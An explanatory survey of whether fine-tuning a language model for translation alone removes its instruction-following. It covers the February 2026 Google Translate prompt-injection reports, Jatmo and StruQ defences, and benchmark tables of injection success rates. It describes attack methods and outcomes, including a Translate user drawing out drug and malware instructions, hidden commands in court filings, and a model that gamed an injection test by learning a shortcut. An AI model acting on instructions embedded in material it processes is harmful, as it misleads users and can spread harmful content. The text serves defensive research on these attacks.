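# Can fine-tuning remove instruction-following from models meant for a single narrow task?

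## How a translation model comes to obey instructions

Many products that do a single job, such as translating text, now run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of writing. These models can also answer questions, draft essays and carry out most requests that a user types, though a translation product needs few of these abilities. Developers usually fit a model to its job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction-following is the ability to produce what a written request asks for, across many kinds of request. Whether a model fine-tuned only to translate loses this ability depends on the training method, and whether the loss is apparent also depends on how thoroughly people test for it afterwards.

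### Google Translate in February 2026

In December 2025 Google began using Gemini, its family of general-purpose language models, for text in Google Translate. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, said the change improved translation quality, especially for idioms and slang. It started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Within two months users noticed that the new mode, which the app calls "Advanced", sometimes answered a request in the source text instead of translating it.

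A Tumblr user posted the first screenshots. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the most careful account. Its author repeated the tests on 7 February from a desktop browser and reproduced all but one of the Tumblr results; the exception produced a refusal. The system answered a question about whether it was conscious in about half of the attempts, though the author gives no count of them. It answered simple arithmetic and geography questions correctly. The effect appeared when the author translated from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English, but not when translating out of English. Rewording the request tended to bring back an ordinary translation.

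Readers who tried to reproduce the behavior got mixed results. By 10 February, one could not reproduce any of it. Another still could from a desktop browser, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone, and guessed that Google was serving different translators to different devices. A third put the chance of reproducing it at about 50% on desktop machines and zero on mobile ones. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported on 9 February that the problem occurred only in Advanced mode and that switching to "Classic" avoided it.

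Google had not commented by then, and no later statement is known. The company's reward scheme also gave security researchers little reason to report the problem. It excludes prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google encourages people to report them by other means. The product has kept changing. In September, 石井 (2026), in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, found the Gemini mode on Android phones in Japan, with the option of going back to Classic. On 2 December, McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, reported that a new speech translation model was reaching the app. The February success rates therefore describe the product only as it was over a few days, and no public retest seems to exist.

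A more serious limit of the case is that outsiders do not know whether Google fine-tuned the model behind Advanced mode or simply prompted a general model to translate. The LessWrong post's title assumes fine-tuning, but its text adds "or whatever Google did instead". Yao's announcement does not settle the question. Google Cloud, which sells translation to software developers, does describe a model "powered by Gemini and fine-tuned for translation" in its documentation, which makes fine-tuning plausible for the consumer app as well. But that is a different service, and nothing public ties the two together. If Google only prompted the model, all of its general ability was still in place and the case tested only a prompt. The case therefore cannot show that fine-tuning fails to remove instruction-following.

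The replies drew more attention than they deserved. Some said that the system was conscious or suffering. Others described its ordinary job and its family, gave its profession as teacher on one occasion and translator on another, or denied that it could speak French. Several trailed off, or had an unfilled placeholder where a film title or a hair colour should have been. As one reader on LessWrong observed, this looks like a model producing examples of possible replies. Such text is poor evidence about inner states, and not much better evidence of which model Google was running. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* mentions that the system identified itself as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but warns against relying on that. The replies do show that some model in the product could still respond to requests unrelated to translation.

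### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, they minimise the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens).

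This stage produces a base model. Pretraining does not distinguish a user's request from other text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, since answers often follow questions in print, or with more questions, as in a questionnaire. The placeholders in the Google Translate replies somewhat resemble such continuations, which may be why the LessWrong title includes the phrase "base model behaviors". But a model with later training can also produce boilerplate when its input looks unlike anything from that training, so the placeholders do not show which kind of model produced them.

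A base model can translate if the developer gives it a few sentences, each beside its translation, and then a new sentence on its own. The most likely continuation is the missing translation. However, *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (2023) notes that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how well the model performs.

Instruction tuning makes the model easier to use. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, covering many kinds of task, and train the model further on them. The quantity they minimise, the loss, is the average over all pairs of

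−log p(response | instruction)

where the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the instruction and on the response so far. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole response then has probability 0.36, and its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 1.02. Training pushes that number towards zero. Repeated over many thousands of varied pairs, it yields a model that answers requests it has never seen, including requests for translation.

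Fine-tuning for translation can use the same loss with a narrower set of pairs. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) gives an example with LLaMA2-chat, a chat model from Meta. Each training input consisted of a fixed instruction followed by the source sentence. The instruction told the model that it was a machine translation system and should return the translation with no comment. The researchers computed the loss only on the response, so the model learned to produce translations given that input but was not trained to produce the input itself.

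Every term in this loss measures the probability of a translation, given the translation instruction and a source sentence. No term covers how the model responds to other instructions or, unless the dataset happens to include them, to source sentences that contain requests. Training will probably disturb the model's other abilities, because they depend on the same weights as translation, but the loss does not specify how. A model could reach a very low loss and either keep or lose the ability to answer questions, and the training curve would look the same in both cases.

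Developers also have a choice about which weights to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights frozen and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W + BA in its place. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number such as 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. That saves memory and lets a company keep one large model with many cheap add-ons. It also means that the original model is still there in full. Anyone who holds the frozen weights and drops the added matrices has the general model back, whatever the adapted version did in tests. (The reverse worry, that so few trained numbers could hardly change behaviour, does not follow. A small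 update in the right place can change a great deal.)

### Instructions inside the text

When someone uses an adapted model, the developer's instruction and the user's text reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put special markers between the two, and training can teach the model to treat whatever follows a marker as material to work on, but this learned tendency can fail. Prompt injection is text in the material to be processed that a model treats as an instruction, and the injection success rate is the share of such inputs on which the model follows the embedded instruction. Google uses the term a little more broadly in its help pages, for any attempt to draw an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool, whether the attacker types the text directly or plants it in content that someone else later gives the tool.

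Understanding an instruction makes it possible for a translation model to obey it, but something in the training has to make obeying a habit. The LessWrong post argues that the weakness is close to inevitable, because a model has to understand a sentence to translate it and so cannot separate text to translate from text to obey. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow. A human interpreter can understand an order and translate it without carrying it out. The post's own results also suggest that understanding does not force obedience, since most variations on the request got a normal translation.

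A dedicated translation network never learns to follow general instructions. Google Translate relied on statistical methods in 2006, as Google recalled on the service's twentieth anniversary, and later on neural networks built for translation. Engineers train such a network only on sentences paired with their translations. If it covers several languages, a tag added to the source text specifies which one to produce. That tag, chosen from a fixed list, is the only instruction the network takes. It processes a request in the source text as another sentence to translate. It may translate the request badly, but it has not been trained to answer questions.

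An adapted general model, by contrast, starts with a very wide range of behaviour, which the developer then tries to narrow. Google Cloud offers both a dedicated neural translation network, which it describes as its fastest option, and the Gemini-based model, which it describes as its best. The February reports fit this contrast if Classic mode runs on a dedicated network, as seems likely. The contrast is not absolute, though. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), language models fine-tuned for translation were almost as robust as the online services and much more robust than general models.

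A product can also offer only one task while running on a broader model. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* tells developers that its speech translator supports "translation only", with no tools or instructions, so they can choose a target language and little else. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the translator, states that it is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, but does not describe how Google narrowed it. The documented restriction covers what developers can configure, and does not establish what happens when a speaker in the audio asks for something.

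### Why remove the ability, and why keep it

The plainest reason to remove instruction-following is reliability. Source texts such as exam papers, recipes and emails from a manager are full of requests, which a translator should turn into the same requests in another language. When it answers one by mistake, the typical user may not notice because they cannot read the original.

Security is a related worry, especially when the text comes from a stranger. In the Google Translate case people typed the requests themselves, so nobody else was misled. The LessWrong author did not test the translation of documents or websites, but noted that these could matter more, since one web page could corrupt the translation for every visitor. People do plant such text; Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a litigant without a lawyer had hidden instructions in court filings, where a person would overlook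 them but an AI summarising tool would not. A translator usually has less power to do harm than an AI agent that can send email or spend money, but one altered sentence in a contract or a medical leaflet could still do harm.

Users can also misuse a translator that follows instructions. The Decoder reports that one person got Google Translate to produce dangerous material, including instructions for making drugs and malware. A company may not have given its translator the same safeguards as its chatbot, and a translator that could only translate would hardly need them.

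Cost is a fairly weak reason to remove a model's general abilities, because fine-tuning a large model doesn't make it smaller. Each token takes the same computation whether or not the model keeps those abilities. Small models are cheaper to run, and speed matters to users; Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* describes an early version of the mode picker with two settings, "Fast" and "Advanced". But developers get these savings only by moving the translation skill into a smaller network, where the loss of general ability may be a side effect of the reduced size.

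However, the general ability is also useful for translation. Google argued that Gemini uses context to translate idioms correctly where a literal version would fail. Customers also want to control the result, and a request for formal address or a shorter text is itself an instruction. Google Cloud lets customers steer its language model with a limited set of sample translations, without a full round of training.

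Google Translate may be becoming less narrow anyway. On 26 February 2026, less than three weeks after the replication, Sheets (2026) announced new buttons for it in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*, including one that lets users ask follow-up questions about a translation. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) described the result as "a more assistant-like experience". A developer could keep the translator narrow by sending those questions to a separate model, but would then have to run two systems. Most developers would like to remove specifically the tendency to act on requests found in the source text, which is closely related to abilities they would like to keep.

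Four kinds of training might separate translation from instruction-following. Single-task fine-tuning uses only translation examples and relies on unused abilities fading. Task-locking adds examples of other requests and trains the model to refuse or ignore them. Unlearning trains directly against the unwanted ability while trying to preserve the rest. Distillation and pruning produce a smaller model, distillation by training a student network to reproduce a teacher's translations and pruning by deleting parts of the original network.

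## What removal can mean and how it is tested

When researchers report that training removed instruction-following from a model, they may mean only that the model stopped answering their test questions, or they may mean that the network no longer contains the ability to answer them. These claims need different evidence, and a developer may need only the weaker claim.

### Four meanings of "removed"

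A model can be:

- narrow by default: it does its task on ordinary inputs;
- narrow under attack: no input gets it to follow another instruction;
- narrow after retraining: a relearning test, which is a short retraining on requests and responses, does not bring the ability back;
- erased: the mapping from instructions to responses is absent from its weights.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and a model can satisfy one and fail the next. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to translate English into French. For a month it translates every email and news article that customers send, so it is narrow by default. Then a customer submits a text containing a request and the model answers it, as Google Translate did for some users in February 2026, so it is not narrow under attack.

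Suppose the company now trains the model on thousands of such texts, until testers can't find one that works. Someone with a copy of the weights then fine-tunes it on 200 ordinary requests and replies, and it starts answering questions about cooking, law and geography that appeared nowhere in the 200. It cannot have learned all of that from so few examples, so the company's training had only blocked the ability, and the fine-tuning restored it.

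The company could also train the model so that small updates to its weights ruin its output. Fine-tuning on two hundred examples would then fail to restore instruction-following, and the model would pass that relearning test. A longer run with other settings might still restore it, because the network never lost what it needed to answer.

Only the weakest claim is easy to check. "Narrow under attack" is a claim about every possible input, and no test can cover them all. If 817 attempts all fail, a standard statistical bound (3 divided by the number of attempts) puts the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and attackers do not choose theirs at random.

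Erasure is harder still, partly because it is unclear what would count. A network has no separate part for answering requests. A model that translates poetry into French must be able to recognize a poem and write French verse, but it might lack the link between being asked for a poem and producing one. Researchers can search for that link with prompts, with retraining or by examining the network's internal activity, but a failed search shows only that those methods did not find it.

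Which claim matters in practice depends on who has access to the weights. If a company keeps them on its own servers, users can only send text, so it is enough that the model keeps to its task under adversarial prompts. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to follow instructions again. If the fine-tuning used LoRA, they may only need to remove the added matrices.

### Understanding a command without obeying it

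A model translating "Write a poem about the sea" into French must choose between "Écris", for a friend or a child, and "Écrivez", for a stranger or a group. To choose well, it has to understand the instruction, which here means recognising a command and guessing who is giving it to whom. The model obeys the instruction if it writes the poem, in either language, and refuses if it replies that it can only translate.

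"Ignoring" a command in the source text could mean leaving the sentence out or translating it like any other sentence. Only the second is correct. Refusing to translate it protects against misuse, but is useless to a teacher translating a worksheet, and suggests that the model treated the sentence as an instruction to itself. Omission may be worse than refusal because it is harder to notice.

Weakening a model's understanding would not solve the problem, because a correct translation can depend on it. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most leading systems translate badly. One is an Italian question asking how to say "formaggio" in English. Most models translated every word, producing an English question that contains its own answer. The correct translation leaves "formaggio" in Italian, which requires understanding what the question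 is asking.

Another of their examples, an English-to-French translation task, includes a note that looks like a correction to the job and names Japanese as the target language. Most of the language models followed the note and produced Japanese. Google Translate correctly translated both the note and the sentence into French. Yet on a harder subset of 911 examples, Google Translate passed between 1% and 4%, depending on which model did the checking, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44%. These are not ordinary success rates, because contributors could submit only examples that nearly all the systems shown to them had failed. Even so, the results suggest that a system can resist embedded instructions without being good at difficult translation. Only three of the benchmark's examples are tagged as injected instructions, so it is little help in estimating how often models obey them.

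There is a reasonable argument that translation needs part of the ability a developer wants to remove. To follow an instruction, a model has to work out what is being requested, be able to produce it, and treat the request as something to act on. A translator also has to work out requests whenever the source contains them. It needs much of the same productive skill, since it has to write letters, recipes and poems in the target language. And it has to act on the customer's requests about the translation. On this view, any training that damages instruction-following will damage translation as well.

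Whether a model acts on a request can depend on where the request appears. If the customer asks for formal address and the source sentence is "Write a poem about the sea", the right output is "Écrivez un poème sur la mer", which follows the customer's instruction and translates the one in the source. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) uses prompts that put the user's instruction and the text under separate labels in a single message. A translator should act only on what is under the first label. Even a dedicated translation network could take a formality tag alongside its target-language tag.

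I think the reply is right about commands in the source text, since a translator never needs to obey those. It is weaker on translation controls, which are instructions about how to translate. A fixed list of tags can cover formality, but not the more unusual requests in the examples that Zouhar and colleagues gathered, such as avoiding vowels in a sentence or fitting an error message into fewer than 20 characters. About a tenth of their examples come with an instruction.

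The field is moving towards such open-ended controls. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, invites teams to run their systems on a shared set of texts. Under the rules of WMT (2026), each text comes with instructions on formality, glossaries, file formats and expressive style, and evaluators count a failure to follow them as a translation error. Tom Kocmi (2026), one of the organisers, told a participant on the mailing list that systems which take no instructions "can easily compete as in the past", and that the instructions would not require reformatting the source. So a translator can still do without free-form instructions, though it will score somewhat lower. A developer who wants to keep free-form instructions needs to remove less, namely the model's tendency to act on requests in the source text and perhaps also on requests in the instruction field that have nothing to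 do with translation.

### Translating questions instead of answering them

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, directly tested whether models obey the source text. They started with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that test whether models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a dedicated translation network and discarded the bad translations. They then made a second version of each question by adding an instruction to answer it. The correct output for both versions is a translation.

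BLEU, the usual automatic measure of translation quality, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. For one question about banned films, a good translation scored 23 and an answer scored 39, because the answer happened to reuse more of the reference's wording. The researchers therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark. This method is simple and mostly sensible, but Llama 2, when given no worked example, often scored well by repeating the English question without translating it.

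They tested six model families, from 61 million to 175 billion parameters: T5, GPT-3 and Llama 2, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each. For German-to-English translation, an average of 90% of outputs passed when the text was a plain question, and 63% when it included the instruction to answer. For English to German, the figures were 73% and 49%. The researchers suggest that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model handles best. The averages include both strong models and some that could barely translate, so the drops between the two conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

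In an earlier contest, larger models had been more open to injected instructions on simple tasks such as repeating text. Sun and Miceli-Barone found this pattern only for some models and settings, so size alone did not determine whether a model obeyed. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German and French, resistance peaked at the second or third of four sizes and then dropped sharply, but two later OpenAI models of the largest size reversed the drop. Llama 2 got worse with size when it had no worked example, but a single example prevented this. Its chat version got worse and then better, and the T5 models showed no clear trend.

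None of those models had been fine-tuned for translation alone. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, which the same two researchers published at WMT 2024, covered eleven language models fine-tuned for translation, along with nine general models, four online services and sixteen other submissions. The researchers used plain questions and five kinds of attack, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives results for plain questions and for the simplest attack.

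| Systems | Plain questions: judged translated | Under attack: judged answered | Under attack: no final question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 46% | 38% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 93% | 26% | 5% |
| Online services | 91% | 14% | 6% |
| Other submissions | 62% | 22% | 28% |

On plain questions, the fine-tuned models did about as well as any other system in the test, so they come close to being narrow by default. They were clearly not immune to attacks, but how often the attacks worked is uncertain. The judge classified 26% of their outputs under attack as answers, yet only 5% lacked a final question mark, and answers seldom end in one, so it probably mistook some odd or partial translations for answers. It also classified 22% of outputs from the "other" group as answers, although that group includes dedicated networks that nobody had trained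 to answer anything.

The advantage of fine-tuning also shrank under a more elaborate attack, where the judge found answers in 39% of the general models' outputs, 31% of the fine-tuned models' and 32% of the online services'. The comparison is between different models, not the same model before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Better translators were slightly harder to divert. An increase of ten BLEU points was associated with an attack success rate about 1.6 percentage points lower, but this relation is weak and accounts for only 14% of the variation between systems.

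These results cover systems from 2024 and earlier, and the 2025 round did not update them. The six test-suite papers in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) deal with gender, legal language, informal writing, English–Russian difficulties and, in two cases, terminology. None tests whether systems answer questions or obey injected instructions. The 2026 main task rewarded following legitimate instructions, a different property that needs different checks. For example, *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a judge model that rates instruction-following from the instruction and the output alone. Without the source text, such a judge can confirm that the French is formal, but a separate rating of translation quality is needed to detect whether the system translated a poem or wrote one on request.

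### What a low injection success rate can hide

An injection success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose. A low rate also does not show that the model did its own task properly, since a translation model that returned nothing for every suspicious text would have a success rate of zero.

Training against a test can also teach a model a trick that works only on that test. *Zuse* (2026) reports a clear case in a model that picks answers from a list of options. After the developers added examples with planted notes to its training, the model followed such notes 0.2% of the time, down from 37.6%. But it was also more accurate with the notes present (81.7%) than without them (75.6%), and an attack should not improve accuracy. Every planted note had named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule out whatever option a note named.

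In a later run, which also differed in another respect, some of the notes named the correct option. The model followed 16.8% of them, against a baseline of 9.6%, and its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 71.9% under attack. This result is more believable, although it looks worse. The equivalent precaution for translation is to mix commands the model should translate with legitimate controls it should obey, and to score the translations as well as the obedience.

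### General benchmarks and the problem of competence

Researchers more often measure instruction-following with general benchmarks. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) describes one of these, IFEval, as checking requirements that a program can verify, such as length, formatting or the use of a given keyword. This makes the scores easy to reproduce, but a response can meet the requirements and still be poor. A model can also meet some of them by accident. For example, a model that translates every request into French will often satisfy a demand for fewer than 100 words, so a model that doesn't follow instructions can still score above zero.

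AlpacaEval covers open-ended requests. A judge model compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. This measures general helpfulness better than IFEval does, but it depends on the judge's preferences. Zouhar and colleagues found that, when judging translations, Gemma 4 ranked its own output well above where other judges placed it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own somewhat below. A low win rate is also hard to interpret, since a refusal, a clumsy answer and a faithful translation of the request can all lose.

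With either benchmark, the result may depend on how the tester presents the request. The model may translate a request that arrives as source text, the translator's usual format, but may answer the same request when it arrives as an ordinary chat message, a format the fine-tuning never covered. Researchers who report a low score need to specify which formats they tried.

There is a further difficulty: a model may fail to do what a request asks because it ignores the request or because it lacks the skill. Farajidizaji and Raina designed a measure to separate the two. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models the same items under two instructions. The standard one asked for the correct answer. The other asked for something that conflicts with the usual task: a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment for a review, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their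 failure rate is

P(original correct answer under the conflicting instruction | correct answer under the standard instruction)

If a model solves 100 items and still gives the correct answer to 95 of them when told to do otherwise, its failure rate is 95%. The calculation excludes items the model could not solve. The table shows standard accuracy, then failure rate, for one dataset from each task, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

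| Parameters | Reading questions | Film-review sentiment | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% / 96% | 82% / 94% | 9% / 61% |
| 2 billion | 81% / 98% | 85% / 84% | 6% / 22% |
| 4 billion | 91% / 81% | 89% / 37% | 48% / 20% |
| 9 billion | 93% / 25% | 90% / 50% | 78% / 5% |
| 27 billion | 95% / 4% | 92% / 9% | 97% / 18% |

The smallest models answered reading questions and classified sentiment well, but they almost always continued with the usual task regardless of the instruction. The largest usually changed their answers. Arithmetic fits this pattern less well. The paper's discussion gives failure rates near 100% for the small models on all three tasks, but their arithmetic rates were about 60% at 0.8 billion parameters and 22% to 24% at 2 billion. The 2-billion model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems in the dataset shown here, so that figure is based on very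 few items. The instruction's wording mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, either. In the arithmetic task, any number other than the original answer counts as a change, including a failed attempt at doubling. With two sentiment labels, a model that guessed at random under the conflicting instruction would have a failure rate of about 50%. In the two tasks other than arithmetic, the researchers read off only the permitted letters or labels, so a model could not refuse.

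All of the models in the study had been through instruction tuning, so a small model that sticks to its task despite a contrary instruction can look narrow even though nobody has removed its instruction-following. A fair test of a translation model would count only requests that the model could carry out before it was narrowed. Otherwise, a model too weak to write a poem would get credit for not obeying a request for one.

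### How fast the ability comes back

All of the measures so far record the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Relearning speed tests how much instruction-following remains in the weights. The tester retrains the narrowed model on a small set of requests and responses, and counts how many examples the model needs to reach a chosen score on kinds of request that were not in the set. The test uses new kinds of request because improvement on the kinds it was retrained on could be fresh learning.

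The number of examples a narrowed model needs to relearn instruction-following means little without a comparison. A useful baseline is the same base model, fine-tuned on the same translations but never instruction-tuned. It is a better baseline than a network with random weights, which would need something like the whole of pretraining before it could answer questions, so any language model would relearn quickly by comparison. If the baseline needs 2,000 examples and the narrowed model needs 200, the narrowed model has probably kept much of what instruction tuning taught it. If both need 2,000, the test has found no trace of instruction tuning, though both models may still hold a good deal that they learned in pretraining.

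Many unlearning methods have failed relearning tests. If an ability returns quickly on unfamiliar requests, that is strong evidence that it was still there. A slow return is weaker evidence that it was gone, because the tester may have used too few examples or a poor learning rate.

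## Training a base model on one task only

A base model fine-tuned only on translations, the baseline for a relearning test, could also be the final product. It would have no instruction tuning to undo. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) proposed building single-task models this way to defend against prompt injection.

### The argument

An application usually sends a language model a single string, P + D, where P is the developer's prompt and D is the data to process, which may come from a stranger. Piet and colleagues trace prompt injection to two causes. The prompt and the data share one channel, and instruction tuning has trained the model to act on instructions wherever they occur. Their remedy rests on a short argument:

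- Language models follow instructions only after instruction tuning.
- A base model trained on one task has had no instruction tuning.
- Instructions in its input therefore cannot hijack it.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, though later experiments give reason to doubt both. The paper also makes a weaker and a stronger version of its claim. The weaker is that the single-task model "has never been trained to search for and follow instructions", and the stronger is that base models "cannot understand instructions". The defence needs only the weaker claim. The stronger one would be a problem for translation, which depends on recognising commands, and it is hard to reconcile with base models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

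The idea slightly predates Jatmo. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen published their 2022 work in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). They argued that an injection would probably fail against a model trained only to translate, because the model could do nothing else. They did not train such a model, but they measured how often an injected instruction made existing models print a chosen phrase. The rate was 8% for GPT-2, 24% for Davinci (the largest GPT-3 model) and 46% for OPT (Meta's counterpart to GPT-3).

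They concluded that more flexible models are more vulnerable, but their numbers support this only weakly. Their text describes Davinci as four times as vulnerable as Ada, a much smaller GPT-3 model, but their tables give 24% for Davinci and 26% for Ada. The OPT result also seems to conflict with the Jatmo argument, since Meta's original OPT models had no instruction tuning. However, the scoring compared the output with the attacker's text, so a base model that repeated part of its input could count as hijacked.

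Sandoval and colleagues also fine-tuned three small GPT-3 models on examples that included planted instructions, and the success rate fell from between 18% and 31% to zero. That method is closer to task-locking, but part of the fall may be due to a change in the starting model. The "before" figures come from models that OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, classes as InstructGPT, its early instruction-tuned series. The same page gives fine-tuning prices only for the base versions, so the "after" models probably began as base models.

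### How the method works

For translation, P is an instruction to translate from English to French, and each input D is a passage from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The developer collects a set of these passages and has an instruction-tuned teacher model M translate each one:

R = M(P + D)

The developer then fine-tunes a base model on the pairs (D, R), so the loss for each pair is −log p(R | D). The resulting model F takes an English passage and returns French. The application now computes F(D) instead of M(P + D), and F never receives a prompt in training or in use.

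The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, but it handles only inputs that the developer believes are harmless. A developer who already has good translations can skip the teacher. Using a teacher is a form of distillation, and Piet and colleagues note that a smaller, cheaper base model may often be enough.

Jatmo's design comes from databases. A well-written program sends a database the command and the user's data separately, so that nothing in the data can act as a command. The comparison makes Jatmo's separation look somewhat stronger than it is, because database software enforces this in its code, while the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on what it learned from a few hundred examples.

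Since P is fixed, every prompt needs its own model. A model trained to translate into French can't produce German, and a customer can't ask it for formal address unless the developer trains another model or adds a tag to the training inputs. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a later defence from several of the same researchers, gives this as Jatmo's main drawback and aims to protect a general model instead.

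A developer with no dataset can generate one. GPT-4 writes ten sample inputs from the task description and, optionally, one real example. It then writes many more, each guided by a random one of the ten, and puts them all into the same format. The teacher supplies the outputs as before.

Piet and colleagues tried this on translation and three kinds of summarising, with up to 800 synthetic training inputs for each, and tested the models on real text. No injection worked on any of the models. When GPT-4 had one real example to imitate in writing the inputs, the models scored within 4% of the teacher. When it had none, they did about as well on translation and review summarising, but scored worse on news summarising because GPT-4's invented articles were too unlike real ones. Synthetic inputs were also less varied than real ones, so the models needed about twice as many.

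### The 2023 results

The main experiment used real inputs for seven tasks: translation, summarising code, product reviews and news, and judging sentiment, toxicity and the similarity of two sentences. The teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the base model was davinci-002, both from OpenAI. About 400 examples per task were enough to bring quality within 2% of the teacher's. For translation and the summarising tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo graded both its own outputs and the fine-tuned model's.

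The researchers attacked each model with 13 injections, ten from a public hacking competition and three they wrote for the task. They placed each injection at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input and reported the best success rate for each position. On average, the best injection worked 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The table gives the results for translation and for the two tasks where any attack on a Jatmo model succeeded.

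| Task | Quality against GPT-3.5-Turbo | Success on GPT-3.5-Turbo (start / middle / end) | Success on Jatmo model (start / middle / end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1% lower | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Review summaries | Same | 98% / 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| News summaries | Same | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% / 0% / 0% |

If translation was tested on 100 inputs, as the news task was, zero successes for a given injection would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Translation may also be an easy case. Characters in novels often tell each other to do things, so the Gutenberg passages probably taught the model to translate commands into French, whereas product reviews contain few commands.

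Every injection was an instruction to output one fixed word, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model output that word and nothing else. A model that printed the word and then translated the passage would have counted as safe. Piet and colleagues acknowledged that this rule undercounts successes. They read the outputs for all 3,900 attacks on the news task and found four partial successes: two where the model printed the word before summarising, and two where it produced nonsense containing the word. The rule therefore excluded very few successes on that task. They describe no similar check for translation.

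The choice of instruction is a more serious limitation. A model's failure to print a fixed word is little evidence of whether it would answer a question or write a poem, as Google Translate did for users in February 2026. The rule also gives the same result whether the output correctly translates the injected command into French or leaves it out.

*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* tests something closer to the behaviour that matters, because its attacks are requests to answer a question. But it doesn't separate the fine-tuned systems that began as base models from those that began as instruction-tuned models, so it can't confirm or refute the Jatmo argument.

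The attacks in the 2023 experiment were also fairly weak. The researchers had chosen the ten competition entries for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and nobody searched for inputs that would work specifically on a Jatmo model. StruQ shows that attacks tailored to a model can succeed far more often. Chen and colleagues trained a base model to follow instructions in a prompt field and ignore those in a data field. Hand-written attacks then succeeded less than 2% of the time, which would make the model look about as safe as Jatmo, but an automated attack that used the model's internal calculations to refine its text succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model.

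One result in the Jatmo paper suggests that the training only partly changed the model's behavior. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. The translation model was unstable at a temperature of 1 and gave good results only at a lower setting. Piet and colleagues suspected that it was switching between the task it was trained on and a base model's default of continuing the text. If so, the few hundred examples had made translation the most likely output without removing the alternatives. Such a model is narrow by default, and the experiment offers some evidence that it stays narrow under a limited set of attacks, but it includes no relearning test.

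### The 2025 retest

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the method with open models and a more systematic set of attacks. They grouped Amazon reviews of beauty products in threes and had GPT-3.5 summarise each group, which gave them 1,500 pairs without instructions. They used LoRA to fine-tune three base models on these pairs: Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 4B and Qwen1.5 0.5B. For comparison, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same data.

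Suri and McCrae generated the attacks with HouYi, a framework that combines and varies pieces of text to produce many injections. The original version uses a language model to evolve its attacks, but they replaced that step with variants they had prepared using ChatGPT. They ran 72 injections with an instruction to add a fixed word to the end of the summary and 72 with an instruction to give the current date.

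| Model after fine-tuning | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | Added the word | Gave a date | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
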